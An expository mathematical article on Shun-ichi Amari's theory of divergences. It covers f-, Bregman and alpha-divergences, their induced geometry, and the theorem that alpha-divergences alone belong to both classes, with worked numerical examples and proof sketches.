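# Shun-ichi Amari's theory of divergences: alpha-divergences, Bregman divergences and the uniqueness results

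## Divergences and the two classes that Amari compared

In statistics, information theory and machine learning, a divergence is a function that measures how far one probability distribution, or one list of positive numbers, is from another. Unlike a distance, it can change in value when the two are swapped. Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematical engineer born in 1936, showed that a divergence gives a space of distributions a geometry. The Kyoto Prize's *Shun-ichi Amari* (2025), a profile for the award he received that year, credits him with establishing information geometry, the field that applies differential geometry to statistical models.

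The two main classes of divergence are the f-divergences, which compare two lists through the ratios of their entries, and the Bregman divergences, which compare them through a convex function. In *α-Divergence Is Unique, Belonging to Both f-Divergence and Bregman Divergence Classes*, Amari (2009) proved that the alpha-divergences are the only family in both classes when the lists can have any totals.

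### Distributions, positive measures and divergences

Let z = (z_1, …, z_n) and y = (y_1, …, y_n) be two lists of positive numbers. A divergence D[z:y] is never negative, and it is zero only when z = y. Unlike a metric, the mathematical version of ordinary distance, a divergence need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Amari (2010), in *Information geometry in optimization, machine learning and statistical inference*, adds the smoothness condition that a divergence between neighbouring points must behave like the square of a distance, so halving a very small gap divides the divergence by about four.

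A list of nonnegative numbers is a probability distribution if the numbers sum to 1, and a positive measure if their total is free. Many signals are positive measures. A greyscale image is an array of brightnesses and a sound spectrum is a list of energies, and neither has a total known in advance. Dividing each image by its total would make it a distribution, but would remove the difference between a dim picture and a bright one. *Families of Alpha- Beta- and Gamma- Divergences* (Cichocki and Amari, 2010) gives a similar reason for leaving the totals free, which is that images of different sizes, or documents of different lengths, can then carry different weights.

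Amari's theorem covers decomposable divergences, which are sums of terms that each depend on one pair of matching entries z_i and y_i.

### f-divergences

Csiszár, Morimoto, and Ali and Silvey arrived at this class independently in the 1960s, as Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, note. An f-divergence has the form

D_f[z:y] = Σ z_i f(y_i/z_i),

where f is a convex function (its graph curves upward) with f(1) = 0. The function f turns the ratio u = y_i/z_i into a penalty, and z_i sets the weight of that penalty in the sum. Every f-divergence is therefore decomposable. For probability distributions, some familiar cases are:

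- f(u) = −log u, which gives the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, Σ z_i log(z_i/y_i);
- f(u) = (√u − 1)², which gives the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√z_i − √y_i)²;
- f(u) = ½(u − 1)², which gives a chi-square divergence, ½ Σ (y_i − z_i)²/z_i.

Amari and Cichocki (2010), in *Information geometry of divergence functions*, explain that f must be chosen more carefully for positive measures than for probability distributions. Adding c(u − 1) to f, where c is a constant, changes the sum by c(Σ y_i − Σ z_i). This change is zero for two probability distributions but generally not for positive measures, so with the wrong f the sum may not be a divergence. For example, if f(u) = −log u, z = (1, 1) and y = (2, 2), the sum is −2 log 2, or about −1.39, and a divergence cannot be negative.

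The remedy is to require a standard f, one with f(1) = 0, f′(1) = 0 and f″(1) = 1. The first two conditions make the horizontal axis the tangent to f at u = 1. A convex function is never below its tangent, so no term can be negative. The condition f″(1) = 1 fixes the scale, since multiplying f by a constant only multiplies the divergence by the same constant. It also makes the graph bend at u = 1, so a term is zero only when its two entries match.

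The standard version of −log u is u − 1 − log u, and it extends the KL divergence to positive measures:

KL[z:y] = Σ z_i log(z_i/y_i) + Σ (y_i − z_i).

In the example the extra term adds 2, and the divergence becomes about 0.61.

### Bregman divergences

Lev Bregman introduced the other class in 1967 to solve problems in convex optimisation. Start from a strictly convex, differentiable function k, and picture its graph as a bowl over the space of lists. Draw the plane that touches the bowl above the point y. The plane lies below the bowl everywhere else, and the height of the gap above the point z is the Bregman divergence:

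D[z:y] = k(z) − k(y) − ∇k(y)·(z − y),

where ∇k(y) is the gradient of k at y, the list of its slopes in each direction.

For a single entry, let k(z) = z log z. Its tangent at y = 1 is the line z − 1. At z = 2 the curve has height 1.386 and the tangent has height 1, so the divergence of 2 from 1 is 0.386. The divergence of 1 from 2, which uses the tangent at 2, is 0.307. The two values differ because the curve bends more sharply near 1 than near 2.

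Pham and Wagner (2025), in *Fast Kd-trees for the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and other Decomposable Bregman Divergences*, list the common choices of k. Half the sum of squares, ½ Σ z_i², gives half the squared Euclidean distance, ½ Σ (z_i − y_i)². The function Σ z_i log z_i gives the KL divergence, including the term Σ (y_i − z_i), which comes from the tangent plane here but had to be added as a correction in the f-divergence construction. Nielsen (2025), in *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications*, treats KL on distributions as the restriction of this more general divergence to lists that sum to 1. The function −Σ log z_i gives the Itakura–Saito divergence, Σ (z_i/y_i − log(z_i/y_i) − 1), which engineers use on speech spectra.

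Each of these choices of k is a sum of terms that depend on one entry each, so the resulting divergences are decomposable. Some Bregman divergences are not, such as the squared Mahalanobis distance, which statisticians use for correlated variables and which has terms that combine different entries.

Bregman divergences are useful in practice because the point c that minimises the average of D[z:c] over a set of data points z is the ordinary mean of the data, whatever k we choose. The clustering method k-means, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points, therefore works with any Bregman divergence in place of squared Euclidean distance. Bregman divergences also obey a version of Pythagoras' theorem, because each makes its space dually flat, meaning that the space has two linked coordinate systems, each with its own kind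 of straight line.

### Information monotonicity

The f-divergences, by contrast, are attractive because they satisfy information monotonicity. If an observer can see only which group an outcome belongs to, telling two distributions apart should not become easier. Merging outcomes into groups must therefore never increase the divergence. It must leave the divergence unchanged only when the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every outcome inside a group, because the merger then loses nothing that helps to distinguish the distributions. Amari and Cichocki trace the idea to work by Chentsov in 1972. It is closely related to the data processing inequality in information theory, which also covers random transformations of the outcomes.

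Take p = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and q = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and merge the first two outcomes to get (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). Since q is twice p for both merged outcomes, knowing which of the two occurred does not help distinguish p from q. KL[p:q] stays at about 0.0915. Half the squared Euclidean distance, however, rises from 0.03 to 0.04, because the two differences of 0.1 combine into one of 0.2, and the square of 0.2 is larger than the sum of the two separate squares. Choosing wider bins can therefore increase the squared distance between two histograms.

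If q is instead (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the ratios inside the group are no longer equal, so the merger loses information. It reduces KL from about 0.120 to 0.0915 but does not change half the squared Euclidean distance, which stays at 0.04 and therefore does not reflect the loss.

That every f-divergence passes the inequality follows from convexity. For two merged entries we need

z_1 f(y_1/z_1) + z_2 f(y_2/z_2) ≥ (z_1 + z_2) f((y_1 + y_2)/(z_1 + z_2)).

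Dividing both sides by z_1 + z_2 gives a weighted average of two values of f on the left and f at the weighted average of the two ratios on the right. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function at an average is never larger than the average of its values, so the result holds for any totals. The rule about equality needs f to be strictly convex. The function f(u) = |u − 1| is convex but not strictly convex. It gives the total variation distance Σ |z_i − y_i|, which satisfies the inequality but stays at 0.4 in the last example even though the merger loses information.

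Conversely, a decomposable divergence that is information monotone must be an f-divergence if there are three or more outcomes. Amari's 2009 paper has a short proof in its appendix, and Jiao and colleagues later added the condition on the number of outcomes.

### The alpha-divergences

The alpha-divergences are the f-divergences that come from power functions. For a real number α other than ±1,

D_α[z:y] = (4/(1−α²)) Σ [ (1−α)/2·z_i + (1+α)/2·y_i − z_i^((1−α)/2) y_i^((1+α)/2) ].

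Nielsen (2020), in *The α-divergences associated with a pair of strictly comparable quasi-arithmetic means*, notes that when α is between −1 and 1, the bracket is a weighted arithmetic mean of z_i and y_i minus their geometric mean with the same weights. The arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean, and the two are equal only when z_i = y_i. Outside that range, the bracket and the factor in front both change sign, so their product stays nonnegative. As α approaches −1 or 1, the bracket shrinks to zero while the factor grows without limit, and their product tends to a KL divergence.

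The table lists the named members and their values for the first pair above, z = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and y = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Column a gives the same parameter in Cichocki's notation.

| α | a | Name | D_α[z:y] | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | chi-square, divided by y | ½ Σ (z_i − y_i)²/y_i | 0.0833 |
| −1 | 1 | KL[z:y] | Σ (z_i log(z_i/y_i) + y_i − z_i) | 0.0915 |
| 0 | ½ | twice the squared Hellinger distance | 2 Σ (√z_i − √y_i)² | 0.0973 |
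| 1 | 0 | KL[y:z] | Σ (y_i log(y_i/z_i) + z_i − y_i) | 0.1046 |
| 3 | −1 | chi-square, divided by z | ½ Σ (y_i − z_i)²/z_i | 0.1250 |

Swapping z and y is equivalent to changing the sign of α, so only α = 0 gives a symmetric divergence. The choice of α matters most when some entries are close to zero. Suppose we fit a model y to data z. For α ≤ −1, the divergence is infinite if y_i is zero where z_i is not, so y_i has to be positive wherever z_i is. For α ≥ 1, it is infinite if z_i is zero where y_i is not, so y_i has to be zero wherever z_i is. Cichocki and Amari call the first behaviour zero-avoiding and the second zero-forcing.

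Their parameter is a = (1−α)/2, which simplifies the product of powers to z_i^a y_i^(1−a) and moves the two KL cases to a = 1 and a = 0. Conventions vary between papers. *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence* (2021) gives Amari's family with the two exponents exchanged, so its α is the negative of the one above. The names of the chi-square divergences vary too. In one of their 2010 papers, Amari and Cichocki give Pearson's name to the version that divides by the first argument, and in the other, to the version that divides by the second.

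The power sum in these formulas is older than Amari's work. Chernoff used it in 1952 to evaluate classification errors, and Rényi built a generalised entropy from powers of probabilities in 1961. Amari and Cichocki credit the alpha-divergence to Havrda and Charvát's 1967 paper, *Quantification Method of Classification Processes*, but that paper defines an entropy, which describes one distribution, whereas a divergence compares two. Havrda and Charvát derive a multiple of 1 − Σ p_i^a from four axioms, with Shannon's entropy as the case a = 1. The physicist Constantino Tsallis rediscovered this entropy in 1988, and it is now usually called Tsallis entropy. Zhu and Rohwer later added the linear terms that extend the divergence to positive measures.

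For probability distributions, the Rényi, Tsallis and alpha-divergences are all functions of the same quantity, Σ z_i^a y_i^(1−a). The Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the whole sum, so it is not decomposable and Amari's theorem does not apply to it.

KL[z:y] is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence, so it has information monotonicity as well as convenient means and projections. Each of the other examples seems to have only one of these sets of advantages. Doubling every entry of z and y doubles any f-divergence, because the ratios stay the same and the weights double. It quadruples the squared Euclidean distance and leaves the Itakura–Saito divergence unchanged, so neither can be an f-divergence on positive measures. The squared Hellinger distance is an f-divergence, but it is not a Bregman divergence in the entries z_i. The only term in the Bregman formula that involves both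 z and y is ∇k(y)·z, which is linear in z, whereas the Hellinger formula contains √(z_i y_i), which is not. These examples leave open whether any divergence besides KL can have the advantages of both classes.

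## The geometry that a divergence gives to a space

KL has convenient projections because of the geometry it gives the space of distributions. A geometry in this sense consists of a way to measure very short distances and a rule for which curves count as straight. Amari and Cichocki obtain both from any smooth divergence by taking its derivatives where its two arguments are equal.

### A ruler from the second derivatives

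Since a divergence has its minimum at z = y, its first derivatives vanish there, and the leading term for a small step dz is quadratic:

D[z + dz : z] ≈ ½ Σ g_ij(z) dz_i dz_j, with g_ij(z) = ∂²D[z:y]/∂z_i∂z_j at y = z.

The array g_ij is a Riemannian metric. It gives the step dz the squared length Σ g_ij dz_i dz_j, which can depend on the starting point. The metric also defines angles. Two steps dz and dw are orthogonal if Σ g_ij dz_i dw_j = 0.

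For KL on positive measures, the squared length of a small change dz is Σ dz_i²/z_i. A change of 0.001 in an entry of 0.01 has fifty times the squared length of the same change in an entry of 0.5. Swapping the arguments of a divergence does not change its metric, so any asymmetry first appears in the third derivatives.

### Two kinds of straight line from the third derivatives

A curve is straight if its direction never changes, but in a general space we need a rule for comparing directions at neighbouring points. Mathematicians call such a rule an affine connection, and its straight curves geodesics. Eguchi showed in 1983 that the third derivatives of a divergence supply two of them:

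Γ_ijk = −∂³D[z:y]/∂z_i∂z_j∂y_k and Γ*_ijk = −∂³D[z:y]/∂y_i∂y_j∂z_k, both at y = z.

Geodesics and dual geodesics can differ even when points have a single entry, as they do for the divergence D[z:y] = z log(z/y) + y − z. Its second derivative in z is 1/z, which does not contain y, so Γ = 0 and z changes at a constant rate along a geodesic. The second derivative in y is z/y², so Γ* = −1/z². The equation for a dual geodesic is z″/z − (z′)²/z² = 0, where the primes are derivatives with respect to time. Its left side is the second derivative of log z, so log z changes at a constant rate along a dual geodesic. Halfway from 1 to 4, the geodesic is at 2.5 and the dual geodesic is at 2.

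*An elementary introduction to information geometry* (2018) explains that if we carry one vector along a curve by the first connection and another by the second, their inner product under the metric stays the same. The average of the two connections is the Levi-Civita connection, whose geodesics are the shortest paths. A symmetric divergence has Γ = Γ*, so both connections equal this average.

### Legendre duality and dual flatness

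For a Bregman divergence, the second derivatives in z are those of k(z) and do not involve y. All the coefficients Γ_ijk are therefore zero, and the geodesics are straight lines in the coordinates z. The dual geodesics are straight in another set of coordinates, the slopes of k:

z* = ∇k(z).

This change of coordinates is the Legendre transformation. Since k is strictly convex, no two points have the same gradient, so we can describe a point equally well by its position z or by its slopes z*. The slopes have a convex function of their own, k*(z*) = max over z of {z·z* − k(z)}, and the gradient of k* leads back from z* to z. In these terms the Bregman divergence is

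D[z:y] = k(z) + k*(y*) − z·y*.

For KL on positive measures we can take k(z) = Σ (z_i log z_i − z_i), which gives z*_i = log z_i and k*(z*) = Σ exp(z*_i).

A space is dually flat if each of its two connections has coordinates in which its coefficients are zero. Here those coordinates are z and z*. Using both also simplifies the calculation of angles, because dz*_i = Σ g_ij dz_j and so the inner product of two steps is Σ dz_i dw*_i, with the first step written in z coordinates and the second in z* coordinates. In Euclidean space, where k(z) = ½ Σ z_i², the two systems are the same and there is only one kind of straight line.

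### The Pythagorean and projection theorems

Let P, Q and R be three points in a dually flat space. Substituting the last formula for D into each of the three divergences gives

D[P:R] = D[P:Q] + D[Q:R] − (z_P − z_Q)·(z*_R − z*_Q).

The final term is zero exactly when the geodesic from P to Q is orthogonal to the dual geodesic from Q to R. In that case D[P:R] = D[P:Q] + D[Q:R], which is the generalised Pythagorean theorem. (The statement printed in Amari and Cichocki's paper pairs this condition with the equation for the reversed divergences, but their proof supports the version here.)

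Consider two binary variables with the joint distribution p = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) over the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each variable is 0 half the time, so the independent distribution with the same marginals is q = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Let r = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) be another independent distribution, in which the first variable is 0 with probability 0.8. Then

KL[p:r] ≈ 0.416 = 0.193 + 0.223 ≈ KL[p:q] + KL[q:r].

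The angle is a right angle because the inner product of p − q = (0.15, −0.15, −0.15, 0.15) and log r − log q, which is about (0.47, 0.47, −0.92, −0.92), is zero. The inner product is zero for every independent r with positive entries, because log r − log q is then a function of the first variable plus a function of the second, and p − q sums to zero when either variable is held fixed. So no independent distribution is closer to p than q is, and the 0.193 is the mutual information between the variables.

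The projection theorem generalises this argument. Suppose P is the data and M is a model, meaning a set of points we are willing to use to describe the data. The point Q in M that minimises D[P:Q] is one where the geodesic from P meets M at a right angle. If M is straight in the dual coordinates, there is only one such point, and D[P:R] = D[P:Q] + D[Q:R] for any other R in M. The first term on the right is the error that comes from the model's limits, and the second is the error that better fitting can remove. To minimise the reversed divergence D[Q:P] instead, we use the dual geodesic, and M has to be straight in z for the same guarantee.

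Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a statistical model, is a projection of this kind when the model belongs to an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. If M is curved, the best fit may not be unique. In Nielsen's example, M is a circle and the average of the data is at its centre, so every point of the circle is equally close.

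### The Fisher metric and the parameter α

Smooth f-divergences have much less geometric variety than the free choice of f suggests. Expanding a standard f around u = 1 gives

D_f[z : z + dz] ≈ ½ Σ dz_i²/z_i + (f‴(1)/6) Σ dz_i³/z_i².

The quadratic term does not depend on f. This result does not cover total variation, because |u − 1| has a corner at u = 1 and so has no second derivative there. For probability distributions, the quadratic term gives the Fisher information, which measures how well observations can reveal a small change in a parameter. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the Fisher information is 1/θ + 1/(1−θ) = 1/(θ(1−θ)). By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of θ from n tosses can have a variance below θ(1−θ)/n.

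The cubic term depends on f through a single number, f‴(1). Amari and Cichocki express it as

α = 3 + 2f‴(1),

and the two connections become

Γ = Γ⁰ − (α/2)T and Γ* = Γ⁰ + (α/2)T,

where Γ⁰ is the Levi-Civita connection and T is an array of third-order coefficients, the same for every f. These are the α-connections. The f of KL[z:y] has f‴(1) = −2 and therefore α = −1, and an alpha-divergence gets back its own α. The average of KL[z:y] and KL[y:z] has α = 0, so its metric and connections are the same as those of the squared Hellinger distance, once we scale that to the standard f.

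Nikolai Chentsov introduced the idea that statistical principles should determine a single metric. Suppose that whenever outcome i occurs, we also toss a coin of known bias λ and record the result. This splits p_i into λp_i and (1−λ)p_i but tells us nothing more about p, so it should not change any length. The Fisher metric meets this condition, since λ²dp_i²/(λp_i) + (1−λ)²dp_i²/((1−λ)p_i) = dp_i²/p_i. Chentsov proved that it is the only metric that meets the condition, up to a constant factor.

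*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) includes a short proof that the invariant metric is unique up to scale. At the uniform distribution, symmetry determines the metric except for its scale, and splitting every outcome equally relates the scales for different numbers of outcomes. A distribution with rational probabilities, such as (1/3, 2/3), can be made uniform by splitting its outcomes, and continuity extends the result to all other distributions. The invariant third-order array is also unique up to scale, so only a single number, α, is left to choose.

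The theorem requires invariance across all finite sets of outcomes. *Compositional Information Geometry of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) points out that other metrics may also qualify if we require invariance only within a smaller family of distributions. Invariance also restricts the metric less on positive measures, where it leaves two functions of the total mass free, according to a theorem of Campbell reviewed in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014). The smooth f-divergences still all give the same metric there, Σ dz_i²/z_i.

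### Why positive measures are flat and the simplex is curved

A space is curved if a direction carried around a small loop can come back changed. A one-dimensional space has no loop that encloses an area, so it cannot be curved. In a decomposable divergence, every derivative that mixes different entries is zero, so each entry acts as a one-dimensional space with its own measure of length and its own two kinds of straight motion. For either kind, we can rescale each entry so that the motion has constant speed, which gives flat coordinates for the whole space. The α-divergences on positive measures are decomposable, so positive measures are dually flat for every α.

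For a given α, rescaling each entry z_i to z_i^((1−α)/2), or to log z_i when α = 1, makes the geodesics straight. The dual coordinates use −α in place of α. Amari calls a monotone rescaling of each entry a representation. Halfway from 1 to 4, the geodesic is at 2.5 for α = −1, 2.25 for α = 0 and 2 for α = 1.

Probability distributions form a simplex, the set of positive lists that sum to 1. Their entries therefore cannot vary independently, and the argument no longer applies. The case α = 0 shows this most clearly. In the coordinates 2√z_i, the metric on positive measures is Euclidean. The squares of the coordinates 2√p_i of a probability distribution add up to 4, so the simplex becomes the part of a sphere of radius 2 where all coordinates are positive. With three outcomes, it is one eighth of the sphere. A straight line in these coordinates between two distributions passes through the ball's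 interior, where the entries sum to less than 1, whereas the shortest path within the simplex is an arc of a great circle.

For three or more outcomes, the α-connection on the simplex has constant curvature (1−α²)/4. This is ¼ at α = 0, the curvature of a sphere of radius 2, and negative when α is below −1 or above 1. At α = −1 the simplex is flat because the probabilities are flat coordinates and Σ p_i = 1 is a linear condition on them. It is also flat at α = 1, because a connection is flat whenever its dual is. The Fisher metric is the sphere's metric for every α, and only the curvature of the connections changes. Zhang (2004), in *Divergence Function, Duality, and Convex Analysis*, found a similar pattern more generally. Any smooth, strictly convex function generates a family of divergences with one metric and with connections that are usually flat only at α = ±1.

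Curvature changes the Pythagorean theorem. For a right triangle on the simplex, with κ = (1−α²)/4, Ohara (2009), in *Geometric study for the Legendre duality of generalized entropies*, gives

D_α[p:r] = D_α[p:q] + D_α[q:r] − κ D_α[p:q] D_α[q:r].

The three corners of the simplex for three outcomes are an extreme case at α = 0. On the sphere they form a triangle with three right angles, and the divergence between any two of them is 4. The formula correctly gives 4 + 4 − ¼·16 = 4 for the third side, whereas the ordinary Pythagorean theorem would give 4 + 4 = 8.

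The correction disappears if we use the Rényi divergence. Ohara's formula is equivalent to saying that the value of 1 − κD_α for the third side of the triangle is the product of its values for the other two sides. This quantity is the power sum Σ p_i^((1−α)/2) r_i^((1+α)/2), and the Rényi divergence is a multiple of its logarithm, so the Rényi divergences of the two sides add exactly. Wong (2017), in *Logarithmic divergences from optimal transport and Rényi geometry*, proved this as part of a wider theory.

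Nielsen (2025) computes averages using the flat space around the simplex, treating the alpha-divergences on the simplex as Bregman divergences restricted to a curved surface. To find the distribution c that minimises the average of D_α[p:c] over several distributions p, we average the distributions in the flat coordinates and then project the result onto the simplex. For an alpha-divergence, this projection is just division by the total. At α = 0, the distributions (0.64, 0.36) and (1, 0) have square roots (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), which average to (0.9, 0.3). Squaring gives (0.81, 0.09), and dividing by the total of 0.9 gives (0.9, 0.1). The ordinary mean is (0.82, 0.18).

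### Versions based on transport

Wong's theory starts from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost. If the cost is the squared distance, the best map sends the mass at z to its dual coordinate z*, and the Bregman divergence measures how much less efficient a different pairing is. A logarithmic cost instead leads to divergences, including the Rényi divergence, that give the space constant curvature.

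Li (2025), in *Transport Alpha Divergences*, instead builds a new family for distributions on a line. Let T be the increasing map that moves q onto p. Its slope T′ measures how much the map stretches each part of q. With s for Li's parameter, the divergence is the average under q of

(1/s²)((T′)^s − s log T′ − 1),

or of ½(log T′)² when s = 0. For normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 2, the s = 0 value is ½(log 2)², or about 0.24. The family has its own geodesics and Pythagorean theorem. However, a pure shift has T′ = 1 everywhere and costs nothing, so the function compares the shapes of distributions and not their positions. Li leaves the extension to higher dimensions and the behaviour of these divergences as loss functions to later work.

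### The canonical divergence

Different divergences can give the same geometry. The metric and connections depend only on the divergence's second and third derivatives at z = y, so adding c Σ (z_i − y_i)⁴ with c > 0 changes the divergence but not the geometry. Felice and Ay (2019), in *Canonical divergence for flat α-connections*, credit Matumoto with the proof that every geometry of this kind comes from some divergence, and note that there are always infinitely many such divergences.

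A dually flat space determines exactly one Bregman divergence, called its canonical divergence. The flat coordinates are unique up to linear changes and shifts, and the convex function k is unique up to linear terms and a constant. None of these changes affects the divergence k(z) + k*(y*) − z·y*. On the simplex with α = −1, the canonical divergence is the KL divergence.

For curved spaces, more than one canonical divergence has been proposed. Ay and Amari proposed integrating t times the squared speed along the geodesic from z to y, with time t running from 0 to 1. When the two connections are equal, this gives half the squared length of the shortest path. Wong defined a different canonical divergence for spaces of constant curvature, which on the simplex is a rescaled Rényi divergence, and asked whether the two proposals agree. They differ at α = 0, where Ay and Amari's divergence between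 two corners of the simplex is π²/2, or about 4.93, and Wong's is infinite. The alpha-divergence itself is 4. All three give the simplex the same metric and connections.

On positive measures this ambiguity does not arise, because the space is dually flat for every α. For one entry with α = −1, Ay and Amari's integral is ∫ t(y − z)²/(z + t(y − z)) dt, which equals KL[z:y]. Felice and Ay did the calculation for general α and obtained the alpha-divergence. The average of KL[z:y] and KL[y:z] gives positive measures the flat geometry of α = 0, but the canonical divergence of that geometry is twice the squared Hellinger distance.

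## Why only the alpha-divergences belong to both classes

The squared Hellinger distance is a Bregman divergence in the coordinates √z_i, where the product √z_i·√y_i in its formula is linear in each argument. It is not one in the entries z_i, because there the formula contains √(z_i y_i). Twice the distance is the canonical divergence of a flat geometry, and canonical divergences are Bregman divergences when written in the right coordinates. Amari's theorem therefore depends on being free to change coordinates.

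### The theorem

Let D be a divergence between positive measures whose totals are free. Suppose that D is an f-divergence with a standard, twice differentiable f, and that it is also a decomposable Bregman divergence in some representation. The second condition means that there are a smooth increasing function r and a strictly convex function U with

D[z:y] = Σ [ U(r(z_i)) − U(r(y_i)) − U′(r(y_i))·(r(z_i) − r(y_i)) ].

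Amari proved that D is then an alpha-divergence, and that every alpha-divergence meets both conditions.

Bregman's own definition is the case r(z) = z. Nielsen calls the wider class "representational Bregman divergences", while Amari calls it "Bregman divergences". In the new coordinates, the wider class keeps the practical advantages of the narrower one, such as centres that are simple means.

### Writing an alpha-divergence as a Bregman divergence

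For α other than ±1, choose

r(z) = (2/(1−α)) z^((1−α)/2) and U(r(z)) = (2/(1+α)) z.

This U is linear in z, but it can still be strictly convex in r, as required, because z is a nonlinear function of r. When α = 0, for example, r = 2√z and U = 2z = ½r².

The derivative of r is z^(−(1+α)/2), so z changes at the rate z^((1+α)/2) as r changes. The slope of U is therefore

U′(r(z)) = (2/(1+α)) z^((1+α)/2),

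and its second derivative with respect to r is z^α, which is positive for every α. Substituting r, U and U′ into the Bregman formula gives, for one entry,

(2/(1+α)) z + (2/(1−α)) y − (4/(1−α²)) z^((1−α)/2) y^((1+α)/2).

This is the alpha-divergence with its bracket multiplied out. The two KL cases need separate choices of r and U. The choice r = z with U = z log z gives KL[z:y], and r = log z with U = exp(r) gives KL[y:z].

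As a check, take α = 0, z = (1, 4) and y = (4, 1). The alpha-divergence is 2[(1 − 2)² + (2 − 1)²] = 4. In the coordinates 2√z the two points are (2, 4) and (4, 2), and half their squared Euclidean distance is ½(4 + 4) = 4.

### Why no other f-divergence qualifies

Now suppose that some f-divergence is a Bregman divergence in a representation r. Write s(y) for the slope U′(r(y)). For one entry, the two forms of the divergence must agree:

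z f(y/z) = (a function of z) + (a function of y) − r(z)s(y).

Differentiating once in z and once in y removes the first two terms on the right, and leaves

(y/z²) f″(y/z) = r′(z) s′(y).

Let h(u) = u f″(u). Multiplying the equation by z turns it into h(y/z) = z r′(z) s′(y), so h(y/z) is a function of z times a function of y. Setting z = 1 and then y = 1 identifies these two functions, up to constants, as h(1/z) and h(y). Since f is standard, h(1) = 1, and the constants cancel:

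h(y/z) = h(y) h(1/z).

In other words, h(uv) = h(u)h(v) for all positive u and v. The only continuous solutions that are positive at u = 1 are powers of u. If we write the power as (α−1)/2, then

f″(u) = u^((α−3)/2).

Integrating f″ twice, with f(1) = 0 and f′(1) = 0, gives the f of the alpha-divergence. Logarithms appear when f″ is 1/u² (α = −1) or 1/u (α = 1).

In both the 2009 paper and the 2010 review, Amari differentiates only in y. This leaves the derivative of the terms in y alone, which the printed proof omits. The omission matters for KL[y:z], where f(u) contains u log u and the omitted term is not linear in y. Taking the second derivative fixes the proof without changing the result.

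The average of KL[z:y] and KL[y:z] fails the test. Its h is ½(1 + 1/u), which gives h(2)·h(2) = 0.5625 but h(4) = 0.625. So no change of scale can make the average a Bregman divergence, although each of the two KL divergences is one in its own scale.

Total variation is not differentiable everywhere, so the proof does not apply to it, but a similar test with finite differences rules it out. For any Bregman divergence in a representation, D[1:3] − D[1:4] − D[2:3] + D[2:4] equals −(r(2) − r(1))(s(4) − s(3)), which cannot be zero. For total variation, which uses |z − y|, the same combination is 2 − 3 − 1 + 2 = 0.

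The same theorem follows from the geometry of positive measures when f has a third derivative. Every such f-divergence gives the positive measures the flat geometry of some α, and the canonical divergence of that geometry is D_α. This argument also rules out changes of coordinates that mix the entries, which Amari's algebraic proof does not cover.

### Without the free choice of representation

If r(z) = z is the only scale allowed, the overlap contains only KL[z:y]. Multiplying every entry of z and y by t multiplies an f-divergence by t. For a small step dz in one entry, a Bregman divergence is about ½k″(z)dz², and the same multiplication changes this to ½k″(tz)t²dz². For a divergence in both classes, the second expression must be t times the first, so k″(tz) = k″(z)/t. Then k″(z) is a constant divided by z, and k is a multiple of z log z plus linear terms.

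This is why two uniqueness results for positive measures can both be right even though they seem to conflict. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, states that only KL is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence, for positive vectors as well as for probabilities. Amari finds that the whole family of alpha-divergences is in both classes. The results differ because Csiszár applies Bregman's definition to the original entries of the vectors and Amari does not.

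Csiszár's result comes from the theory of inference in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (Csiszár, 1991). The theory concerns how to infer the true list p from a prior guess q and some linear constraints on p, such as the sum of two of its entries. Csiszár looked for rules that satisfy certain axioms. Two of them, regularity and locality, already imply that the rule minimises a sum of terms that each depend on one pair (p_i, q_i). Regularity covers basic consistency, such as keeping the prior guess if it satisfies the constraints. Locality requires that separate constraints on two groups of entries lead to separate inferences. These two axioms therefore imply decomposability, which Amari assumes.

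Another axiom, transitivity, requires that updating on some constraints and later on further ones give the same result as starting again from q with all of them. This restricts the rule to Bregman divergences. A scaling axiom restricts it to f-divergences instead. It requires that, if all we learn is the sum of two entries, we divide the new sum between them in their old proportions. If the prior guesses are 0.2 and 0.3 and we learn that the sum is 0.6, the new values must be 0.24 and 0.36. Minimising squared Euclidean distance violates this axiom because it adds the same amount to both entries, giving 0.25 and 0.35. A rule that obeys all of these axioms must minimise KL[p:q].

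Amari presents the 2009 theorem as an extension of this work to nonlinear constraints. Minimising D_α[p:q] in stages also gives consistent results, provided that the constraints are linear in p_i^((1−α)/2) rather than in p_i. For example, if the entries are wave energies, α = 0 suits constraints that are linear in the amplitudes, which are proportional to the square roots of the energies. Whether the larger family is useful for a problem depends on whether the problem's constraints have this form.

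Zhang had already proposed choosing a representation separately from the convex function in a 2004 paper, as Amari acknowledges. Zhang worked with probability densities, whose numerical values depend on the reference measure, much as a population density depends on the unit of area. He showed that the power representations and their logarithmic limit are the only ones for which the choice of reference measure does not matter. In the alpha-divergence, the exponents of z and y add up to 1, so a change of reference measure rescales the product of powers by the same factor as z and y. Zhang combined these representations with a second parameter to get a two-parameter family of divergences, all with the Fisher metric. The family contains the alpha-divergences, and also the Jensen differences, which compare the value of a convex function at an average with the average of its values.

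### When the total is fixed at 1

For probability distributions, only KL and its reverse belong to both classes, even when the representation can be chosen freely. With three or more outcomes, the simplex is curved for every α except ±1, and a Bregman divergence needs a flat space. The reverse divergence KL[q:p] is a Bregman divergence in the coordinates θ_i = log(p_i/p_n), for i from 1 to n − 1, with the convex function log(1 + Σ exp(θ_i)). It does not qualify under Bregman's definition, because the term −q_i log p_i is not linear in p_i. Amari's 2009 paper gives KL as the only divergence in both classes in its abstract, but includes the reverse as well in its corollary.

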